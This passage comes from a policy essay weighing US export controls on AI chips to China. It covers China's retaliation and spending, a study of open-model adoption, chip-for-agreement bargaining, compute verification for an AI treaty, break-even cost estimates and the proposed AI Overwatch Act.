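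*Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls against Zilan Qian, who argues that Americans damage safety work in China by presenting export controls as a safety measure. The essay concedes much of her point. People may agree that fewer countries should control powerful AI, but they won't agree on which ones, and American researchers tend to assume that the US should be among them. But it argues that containment and cooperation can coexist because different organisations work on each. The US government and the research institute RAND work on controls, while METR, which evaluates AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, work on cooperation. It adds that Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

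That division of labour probably works better for scientists than for governments, because the same government would have to enforce the controls and negotiate a pause. But the official record gives it some support. China signed the declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, two weeks after BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. When Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington in July 2024, it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, not the chip controls.

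The essay accepts that controls make cooperation somewhat harder. It suggests banning chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with checks for dangerous uses. BIS did nearly the reverse in 2026, when it eased sales of the H200 and then restricted renting.

### China's plans before the controls

China had set up its chip fund, launched "Made in China 2025" and decided to compete in AI before the controls began. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) also cites the 2016 science plan, which made technological self-reliance a national priority.

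China's 2021 five-year plan, which supporters of the controls often add to the list, is weaker evidence. By then Chinese planners had seen the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts in 2018 and blacklist Huawei in 2019. The plans up to 2017 are more convincing. They show that China wanted to lead in AI and depend less on foreign technology without an American chip ban to provoke it, though they can't show how much money and urgency the ban added.

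### How Beijing responded to each round

China responded to the first controls mainly with words. The day after BIS announced them, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

Beijing's material countermeasures began in 2023 and mostly concerned minerals that American manufacturers buy from China:

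| Chinese measure | American or allied step just before it | What Chinese officials said |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for exports of gallium and germanium | The Netherlands restricts chipmaking equipment | Not aimed at any country |
| 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite | BIS tightens the chip controls, 17 October | Not aimed at any country |
| 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS restricts memory and more equipment, and blacklists about 140 companies, 2 December | Washington had abused export controls |
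| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Trump announces worldwide tariffs, 2 April | A security measure, announced alongside retaliatory tariffs |
| 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | BIS extends its blacklist to subsidiaries, 29 September | A lawful measure, though officials also complained about the American rule |

Officials openly connected the December 2024 ban to American export controls, but for the earlier measures only the timing suggests a connection. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* reports that Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, traces the October 2025 dispute to the American decision of 29 September. Many in Washington saw China's response as out of proportion.

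All these measures were retaliation rather than racing. Refusing to sell gallium raises costs for American manufacturers and gives Beijing something to bargain with, but it doesn't help anyone in China train a better model.

China's spending on AI comes closer to racing. The chip fund's large 2024 round helped to set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to become self-reliant in AI and overcome its difficulties with advanced chips. Even without a mention of the United States, his audience would have understood that US controls made those chips hard to get.

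The controls very likely explain some of China's emphasis on domestic chips, but they are a weaker explanation for the overall rise in its AI spending. American companies also spent far more on AI after ChatGPT came out, even though they faced no ban on buying chips.

### The turn to open models

Jin and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers who couldn't rely on American chips and services responded to the controls differently, by turning to open-weight models they could adapt and run themselves. Huawei had done something similar after it lost access to parts of Google's Android, when it helped develop an open operating system.

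To test this, Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy dates: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers the researchers classed as Chinese, compared with 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference was largest around the export controls. To allow for general changes in activity, they compared these projects with software unrelated to language models.

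The result is suggestive, but the study has a serious problem identifying where developers are. It classes them by the time of day they were active. Everyone active up to hour 17 counts as Chinese and everyone later as American, so the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day and the American group only six. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning on the American East Coast. A window three times as long could make the Chinese group's rise three times as large as the American group's. It was about 12 times as large, so the longer window doesn't explain the whole difference, but some of the rise may have come from developers in Europe.

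Another problem is that the study compares activity within five weeks of each event, and DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Developers may have been copying projects because of that release rather than the controls.

Jin and colleagues also found that China published more papers than before, relative to the United States, on getting by with less computing power. They measured this by the difference in the number of papers, not by the share of research on the subject. Suppose China had started with 100 such papers a quarter and the United States with 80. If Chinese output in every field of AI then doubled and American output rose by half, the gap would grow by

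(200 − 120) − (100 − 80) = 60 papers

even if neither country had become more interested in efficiency. The finding fits what Chinese developers say about their chip shortage, but general growth in Chinese research could explain part of it.

Chinese policy also favoured openness before the controls. The 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open innovation, and the 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source communities. The study reports only an association between American policy and the turn to open models.

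If the controls did encourage Chinese companies to give their models away, this may have made AI harder to govern without making China race. A company that releases its model freely isn't obviously trying to get a decisive lead. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a later agreement to restrict dangerous systems would have less effect.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

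Several scholars doubt that China is trying to build superintelligence before America does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". It notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons, and that Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were in such a race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of these actors work in the technology industry, which benefits if Washington fears China.

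Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, gives a similar account in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. He says China's AI community thinks more about practical applications than about when general AI will arrive or about AI that improves itself. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's view that China has a "fast follow" strategy of copying the leaders' advances and concentrating on putting them to use. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" programme fits this description, since it is mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services.

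The evidence that China is pursuing general AI comes mostly from its companies. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long wanted to build general AI. In 2023 the Politburo told officials to "attach importance" to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Outsiders still disagree about which the Politburo meant.

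*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reviews existing research and has no new data on Chinese decisions. Its case for doubting that China is racing rests largely on what China says and does in public, and a government that had decided to race might well keep quiet about it. The argument from the openness of Chinese models could also weaken soon. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, China's Commerce Ministry has been talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had made no decision by July.

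If the doubters are right, the strongest version of the provocation argument looks wrong, because four years of controls have not produced a visible Chinese race to superintelligence. The controls may still provoke such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China could feel forced to race if American talk of a race takes hold. It also treats Washington's decision to sell the H200 as a sign that the United States isn't racing consistently either.

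China may also be holding back because it has too few chips to race. A country with about an eighth of the world's AI computing power has good reason to copy the leader and concentrate on applications. If so, the controls are preventing a race, and repeal could help start one. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with much confidence whether China would race if it had the chips.

### After the loosening of December 2025

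If the controls had been provoking China, relaxing them should have softened its policy at least a little. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales is the best test so far, and China's policy softened very little afterwards. The Foreign Ministry responded with a stock phrase about mutual benefit, and regulators then limited purchases of the chip. By the summer the Commerce Ministry was considering its own export controls on AI models.

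Rhetoric is harder to judge. Jin and colleagues report that at the World AI Conference in 2026, Xi called on the world to encourage openness, cooperation and sharing in AI. But he had made a similar appeal in October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the controls, so the 2026 appeal can't be attributed to the loosening. In spring 2026 the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian was still warning that barriers built in the name of security could stifle AI worldwide, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*.

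The H200 decision was a poor test of how Beijing would respond to full repeal, though. Washington kept its ban on the best chips and took a quarter of the proceeds from the ones it allowed. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments that Chinese companies were copying American models. By July, according to the Sinica Podcast, Washington was also moving to restrict the entry of Chinese open models into the United States. Chinese officials would have had trouble seeing these policies as friendlier. The decision suggests only that selling China somewhat better chips doesn't earn much goodwill.

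A truce reached a month earlier worked better. In November 2025 Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for a year, and China suspended the rare-earth controls it had imposed in October in response to that rule for the same period. Beijing did back down when Washington did, but in a negotiated exchange. Washington hadn't made the H200 conditional on anything, and China offered nothing comparable in return.

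### Whether the rule or its enforcement provokes

Critics who favour repeal say that a leaky control offends China as much as a strict one. The timing of China's responses partly supports them. Beijing announced its December 2024 mineral ban one day after the American rule, long before the rule could have left any Chinese company short of chips, so Beijing was evidently reacting to the announcement.

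Chinese companies react more to shortages than to the controls themselves, as their late switch from Nvidia to Huawei suggests. A control that lets many chips through would therefore do less to push them towards domestic chips, though the Chinese government would still respond with angry statements and bans on mineral exports.

Enforcing a rule can also provoke China more than the rule itself. When Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at America's request, over alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, China detained two Canadians within days. The September 2025 rule that preceded China's widest rare-earth controls was also an enforcement measure, because it stopped blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. China had become better at retaliating by then, so its harsher response may partly reflect greater confidence. Even so, stricter enforcement of leaky controls will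 probably draw a reaction from Beijing. It is too soon to tell how China will respond to the blacklisting of Megaspeed and the new limits on renting.

### What repeal would undo

Some supporters of the controls say that they have already damaged relations with China, so lifting them would give up their benefit without undoing the damage. Critics answer that withdrawing a hostile measure is better for trust than continuing it, even if never adopting it would have been better. They point out that America and China fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States was ready to grant China permanent normal trade relations. That example shows that trust can recover, but that it may take decades.

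Jervis gives a reason to expect a slow recovery. No government can bind its successors, and states often resist depending on each other because dependence gives the other side leverage. BIS could restore the controls as quickly as it lifted them, so Chinese planners would take a large risk if they stopped building their own chips. Repeal might ease diplomatic tensions without much changing China's chip-building programme.

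Repeal can make the race safer without restoring all the lost trust. In the earlier example of controls that leak badly, repeal would have to undo a little over half of the enmity the controls had added.

But repeal, as defined here, covers only AI chips. Beijing's two strongest responses, in December 2024 and October 2025, followed American steps that mainly concerned memory, chipmaking equipment and blacklisted companies. Repeal would leave the equipment controls and the blacklist in place, so China would still have some of its main grievances. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes all these measures as a single American effort to control "choke points" in China's technology supply. If Chinese leaders see them the same way, repealing only the chip controls is unlikely to end their resentment of the whole effort.

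## Trading the controls for an agreement

Repeal would let Chinese companies buy the chips even if Beijing did nothing in return. In an exchange, Washington would lift the controls only if Beijing took a specific step, such as accepting limits on dangerous AI or guaranteeing supplies of rare earths. The truce of late 2025 and the H200 decision suggest that Beijing has so far responded better to exchanges.

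The chance of trading a control for a concession can justify keeping it, even if it does more harm than good. In the earlier hypothetical, a control that stops a third of the chips produces 33 units of benefit and 40 of harm, a net harm of 7. Suppose these are yearly amounts, and China would make a concession worth 20 in return for repeal. Accepting the net harm for another year is worthwhile if the chance of a deal that year is above 35% (0.35 × 20 = 7). If the chance is lower, Washington should repeal the control now.

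### What gives Washington leverage

Washington can trade away a control only if Beijing wants the chips and the control keeps them out of China. Beijing must also believe that Washington will lift the control if they reach a deal and keep it if they don't.

Chinese companies clearly want the chips, but they don't negotiate for China. Beijing has limited purchases of the H200, so it probably places little value on permission to buy more. It might concede more for Blackwell chips, or for the chipmaking machines that would still be controlled after repeal.

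Beijing also seems to want protection from future controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that it is trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Washington might therefore get more from Beijing by promising not to add controls than by repealing existing ones.

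Leakage reduces what China would gain from a deal. By the earlier rough estimates, lifting the controls would add 0.8 million to 2.4 million H100-equivalents to the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can already use. If the new limits on renting took away the roughly 1 million they rent abroad, lifting the controls would add 1.8 million to 3.4 million.

The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Washington is now trying to close both routes. If it succeeds, it will have more to offer in negotiations, but it will also have angered Beijing before they start.

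A promise to lift the controls is hard to believe, because BIS can restore them overnight. Trump may also be unable to keep such a promise. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales whatever he agreed with Xi. His administration is divided too. Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

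The threat to keep the controls is no more credible, because Beijing may expect to get the chips without conceding anything. Trump suggested to Fox News in November that the United States could sell China Blackwells in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That month he also lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that this was "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in selling them technology. Two years is a long time in AI, but Beijing will not concede much to get the chips sooner if it expects to get them anyway.

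China could also abandon a promise to limit its AI work once it had received all the chips, and Washington couldn't recall them. Licensing the chips in batches, for as long as China kept its side of the deal, would reduce that risk.

### Chips in US–China talks since 2025

Washington came closest to openly trading away a control when it let H20 sales to China resume in the summer of 2025. Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal to restore supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. If so, Washington gave up little in return, since Beijing then rejected the chip.

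Trump and Xi agreed on a wider truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, Trump told reporters that they had discussed semiconductors, though not the most advanced ones, and that Nvidia would talk to China about exports. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), lists no concession on AI chips. The only US export control it lists is the suspended rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its October rare-earth controls and promised to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year.

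Trump approved exports of the H200 to China in December 2025, outside any published agreement between the two countries. When he and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they created a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) mentions neither chips nor AI. But the leaders did discuss AI regulation at that meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), so the omission of chips from the fact sheet doesn't prove that nobody raised them.

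In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Chips don't appear among the eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), or in the American statements on AI quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, which sounds like a complaint about the controls. Before the visit, Chinese commentators were predicting that Washington would tighten the controls further, Asia Times (2026) reported.

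BIS announced its limits on renting on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. That day Trump described the disagreements in his administration over chips and said of China, "you don't want to insult them" (IBTimes UK, *Trump Lands in China Saying US Won't 'Insult' Beijing Over Chips*).

Yet CNA reports that chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's account of the meeting, and that the White House had not yet released its own account. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He also said the two sides should manage any disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately, which NDTV interprets as a veiled reference to the new American measures.

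On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to develop "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. At the same briefing, according to KJZZ, he said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, though he warned that "they'll make them themselves". The leaders' public statements don't connect chip sales to the guardrails, though they may have linked them in private.

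Beijing treats the chip controls as part of the truce. Its Commerce Ministry said that the November rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. The published terms from Busan give that claim little support, since the only export control Washington promised to suspend was the rule on subsidiaries. On 24 November, despite its threat, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further.

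The leaders will have another chance to bargain in Miami, where they are due to meet on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before much of the truce expires on 10 January 2027. The German market report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as the expected subjects.

### Whether security controls belong in trade talks

One objection to trading the controls is that governments shouldn't bargain over security measures in trade talks. Chinese soybean purchases don't make the weapons programmes that BIS cited to justify the controls less dangerous. If Washington traded the controls for farm exports, allies that had restricted their own companies at its request might conclude that the security argument had been a pretext. China would also learn that it could get American controls lifted by imposing its own on rare earths.

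Washington ignored this objection once, when it suspended the subsidiaries rule as part of a package that also covered soybeans and port fees. The objection seems right about trading controls for soybean purchases, but too broad if it also rules out trading them for an AI agreement. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons because each expected to be safer as a result. Trading chips for verified limits on dangerous AI could make sense for the same reason.

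The two kinds of deal are hard to keep apart because the same leaders discuss both at the same summits. Farm trade is also easier to settle. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, says both sides may want to start with something easy that shows results. Washington could then use up its leverage on trade before the AI talks made progress.

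Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls provide much leverage, arguing that better algorithms and model designs are making chips less of a chokepoint. It also calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". But if chips are becoming less important, that is a reason to trade the controls soon rather than to rule out a trade.

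### Talks first or controls first

People who want an AI agreement disagree about whether to negotiate before putting pressure on China. Some would first offer China an international safety framework on equal terms and impose controls only if it refused. China would then know why it faced the controls and how to end them, much as Russia knows it faces sanctions because it invaded Ukraine. The United States made no such offer when it announced the chip controls in October 2022.

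The best objection is that China could keep talking for years while it bought chips. If it bought 3 million H200s during talks that failed, the earlier estimate implies that its lag would shrink by about three months. Lifting the controls also might not make an agreement much more likely, because American politics could be the larger obstacle. Until November, Trump insisted that regulating AI would help China take the lead.

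Since the controls already exist, Washington can no longer follow this order exactly. It could come close by announcing that it would lift them once China joined a safety framework. But China might join the framework and still use the chips to design missiles, so the offer would conflict with BIS's original reasons for the controls.

Others would keep the controls and negotiate from a lead, roughly the order Amodei proposes. If China can't win the race, it gives up less by agreeing to limits, and if the United States is well ahead, it can slow down during the talks without falling behind. If the talks fail, the United States still has its lead.

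But China would be reluctant to sign an agreement that kept it in second place. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled nuclear materials everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. A country that is comfortably ahead may also lose interest in limiting itself. And if its pressure fails to produce an agreement, its rival will be more hostile than before.

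An American lead of about seven months is probably too short to force China into an agreement. This weakens the case for putting pressure on China before negotiating, but it doesn't show that Washington should lift the controls before talks begin. Washington could keep the existing controls and add no new ones during the talks. Beijing seems to want something like this, and it wouldn't require any new chip sales. But Chinese companies could keep using any loophole they found while the talks went on.

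### Tracking chips to verify an agreement

If the two countries agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. Ansari explains that computing power is a good thing to check because large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Inspectors can also measure a run by the number of operations the chips perform.

Suppose the agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 working at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in

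10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. Inspectors who couldn't account for 100,000 H100s therefore couldn't rule out a violation that took only a month. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than six times as large, though it would be hard to gather chips from many small buyers into one cluster.

If Washington stopped tracking chips now, inspectors might later have to search for millions of them without knowing who bought them or where they went. Repeal wouldn't have to cause this problem, because legal sales leave better records than smuggling and Congress could require location checks without restricting sales. But the location checks in the Chip Security Act are meant to help enforce the controls, so chipmakers would have a strong argument for dropping the checks once the controls were gone.

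But China would not accept the American system as verification. An American company or agency would run the checks, and only on chips sent abroad. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and China would want to know what was happening in the data centres there. The checks would also miss Huawei's chips, and by ChinaTalk's estimates Chinese-made chips supply about half of the computing power inside China.

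After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined reciprocity as neither country standing above the other, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was talking about relations in general, but a system in which only Americans inspected would not meet that definition. It could also make an agreement harder to reach if Beijing came to see every location check as spying.

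American tracking could still help by giving engineers practice in checking large numbers of chips. The two governments could later jointly run servers in both countries to do this checking.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, and Ansari finds that the tools most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in data centres that cooperated. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they offer little protection against an owner trying to cheat.

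Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, an agreement couldn't rely on them until sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, which would have such counters only if Beijing agreed to install them. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because a determined government could find a way to tamper with any chip.

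## Comparing repeal with the alternatives

An AI agreement that inspectors could verify is probably years away. For now, Washington has to choose whether to repeal the controls, allow sales of older chips to China, keep the present rules, or tighten them.

### A break-even test

A control is worth having if

*b* × *q* > *P* + *R* + *E*

- *q* is the computing power that the control keeps from Chinese companies.
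- *b* is the value to the United States of keeping out each unit.
- *P* is the cost of provoking China, including retaliation and a more dangerous race.
- *R* is what the United States loses in sales.
- *E* is the cost of enforcement, including the time companies spend on compliance.

This is only an aid to reasoning, because nobody has measured *b* or *P*. The other two costs are easier to judge. *E* is probably the smallest, since BIS asked for only $301 million for its whole enforcement unit. For *R*, MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that some analysts thought the H200 policy could earn Nvidia up to $30 billion in a year. Actual sales have been much lower, and Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, according to Eastland. The national loss is smaller still, because Nvidia can sell many of the chips elsewhere.

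Suppose that keeping one H100-equivalent out of China is worth $10,000 a year to the United States, and that the control costs $12 billion a year: $6 billion for provocation, $5 billion for lost sales and $1 billion for enforcement. The earlier estimate that the control keeps out 800,000 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents then puts its benefit at $8 billion to $24 billion a year. The break-even point is 1.2 million, so repeal looks better at the low end of the estimate and the control is well worth keeping at the high end. Two people who agree on every other number could therefore still disagree about repeal because they disagree about how many chips the control keeps out.

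Stricter enforcement is worthwhile if its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost. BIS wants $179 million more for enforcement than it had in 2026. If keeping one H100-equivalent out of China is worth $10,000, the extra enforcement would break even by keeping out about 18,000 more, which is less than 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled through 2025. If the crackdown also led China to retaliate at a cost of $1 billion, it would have to keep out about 118,000 more to break even.

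### What repeal could recover

Repeal is worthwhile only if the harm it undoes outweighs the benefits it gives up. The United States adopted these controls four years ago, and some of the harm will remain if it drops them. Chinese leaders may go on distrusting Washington, and Nvidia's sales may not return if Beijing blocks them. Many arguments for repeal apply only the break-even test, which doesn't account for this lasting harm.

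The table compares what could happen after repeal in the case where the control looked like a mistake, with a benefit of $8 billion and costs of $12 billion.

| After repeal | Costs recovered | Benefit given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's trust returns and its companies buy freely | $12 billion | $8 billion | Repeal |
| The distrust remains, but Chinese companies buy freely | $6 billion | $8 billion | Keep the control |
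| The distrust remains and Beijing admits a fifth of the chips | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | Repeal, narrowly |
| The same, but Beijing reserves those chips for training its best models | $2 billion | $4 billion | Keep the control |

If Chinese companies buy freely, repeal is worthwhile only if it undoes more than a third of the provocation. In the third row, Beijing's import limits reduce both the sales and the computing power, so repeal changes little. In the last row, Beijing admits few chips but puts them where they help most, so the United States loses half of the control's benefit and gains a fifth of the sales. Beijing reportedly adopted a similar policy for the H200.

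The table also overstates the savings from repeal. It includes the whole cost of enforcement, but BIS would still have to keep chips from Russia and Iran.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to determine whether China would stop or reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips. If China would keep up those efforts anyway, repeal would recover much less than Huang suggests.

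### The case for full repeal

Few serious writers propose full repeal. Even Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, argues for competing in China "within national security limits", in the words of Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). At his Senate hearing, he said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Think tanks that want looser controls, such as ITIF, generally want to keep some limits too.

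The argument for full repeal is strongest if the controls now achieve very little. Washington would then be provoking China's resentment for little benefit, while smugglers collected money that Nvidia could have earned. Legal sales would also leave better records than smuggling does. BIS could move its investigators to chipmaking equipment, which is probably easier to police because only a few companies make the most advanced machines and their engineers visit regularly to service them. Full repeal might also win more goodwill than the H200 decision did.

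But even the low end of the earlier estimate, 800,000 H100-equivalents kept out of China, is not a small number. Repeal would also let China buy Nvidia's best chips to train its best models, which is probably the use where each extra chip helps it most.

### The case for selling older chips

A more common proposal is to sell China chips that are a generation or two old while still refusing to sell it the machines to make its own. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) calls the relaxed policy on the H200 "the right direction", and ITIF would loosen the chip controls further. Trump has repeatedly said China shouldn't get Blackwell chips.

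The appeal of selling China older chips is that Nvidia earns money and keeps some Chinese customers, while American developers always have better chips. Nvidia's B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, so an American company can fit the same computing power into far fewer machines and use less electricity. But a Chinese company can make up much of the difference by buying more H200s, so the policy also needs a limit on quantity. The present cap is tied to American sales, which makes it loose for a popular chip.

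This policy relies heavily on the equipment controls, which Congress is considering tightening too. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to foreign toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. An earlier version would have banned ASML's engineers from servicing certain machines already in China, but Eastland reports that the current one would allow it with American permission. ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue in China this year, so allies would bear much of the cost.

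### The case for the present rules

The Trump administration prefers to decide sales case by case. Roll Call reports that in January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the AI Overwatch Act and endorsed a post saying it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA". If BIS can loosen or tighten its licensing at any time, it can respond quickly to a new Chinese model or a concession from Beijing. There is also a case for waiting until the summer, when officials should know much more about whether the new limits on renting chips are effective.

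So much discretion gives companies a strong reason to lobby the people who exercise it. Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence conditions for the H200, according to congressional disclosures described by Seattle Chinese Times. It isn't clear whether their suggestions affected the final rule. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has pointed out that Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards the White House ballroom some months before Trump approved the H200. Because the policy depends so much on one man, it is hard to dispel the suspicion that the gift influenced his decision, though the timing doesn't show that it did. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that a law would stop a future president from trading the controls away "over dinner".

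### The case for stricter controls and the AI Overwatch Act

Supporters of stricter controls argue that Washington hasn't yet tried to make its policy work. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, write that the government can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compares chips to weapons, and said in January that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for Xbox games.

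Mast's answer is the AI Overwatch Act, the bill his committee approved by 42 votes to 2. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Jim Banks, introduced a Senate version in April 2026. It would write the licence requirement into law, so BIS could no longer repeal it overnight. It would also cancel existing licences and divide chips into two groups:

- Restricted chips have a TPP of at least 21,000, which includes the Blackwells. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell them to China.
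- Other covered chips, such as the H200, could still get licences, but only after the government had sent Congress a national AI strategy and then given 30 days' notice of each licence.

A chip that first goes on sale after 1 January 2026 counts as restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H800 to fall just below the limit.

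The bill sets no deadline for the AI strategy, and BIS would have to refuse all licences until two weeks after Congress received it. Even then, the certificates that officials would have to send Congress before each sale could be very hard to sign. One must state that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, even indirectly. It isn't obvious how anyone could certify this for Alibaba or Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with military links. Another certificate must state that the sale won't harm the American lead over China in total computing power, which, read strictly, would rule out any large sale.

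Congress's power to block a licence has attracted the most attention but may matter less. It is missing from the Senate version but appears in the text Mast offered as an addition to the defence bill in June (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales and has never stopped one that way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

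It isn't yet clear how long the ban on Blackwells would last. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describes the January version as a two-year ban. The Senate text has no end date but lets BIS change the technical limits two years after the strategy is submitted. By December, Eastland was reporting a ban of at least 18 months and new provisions against renting.

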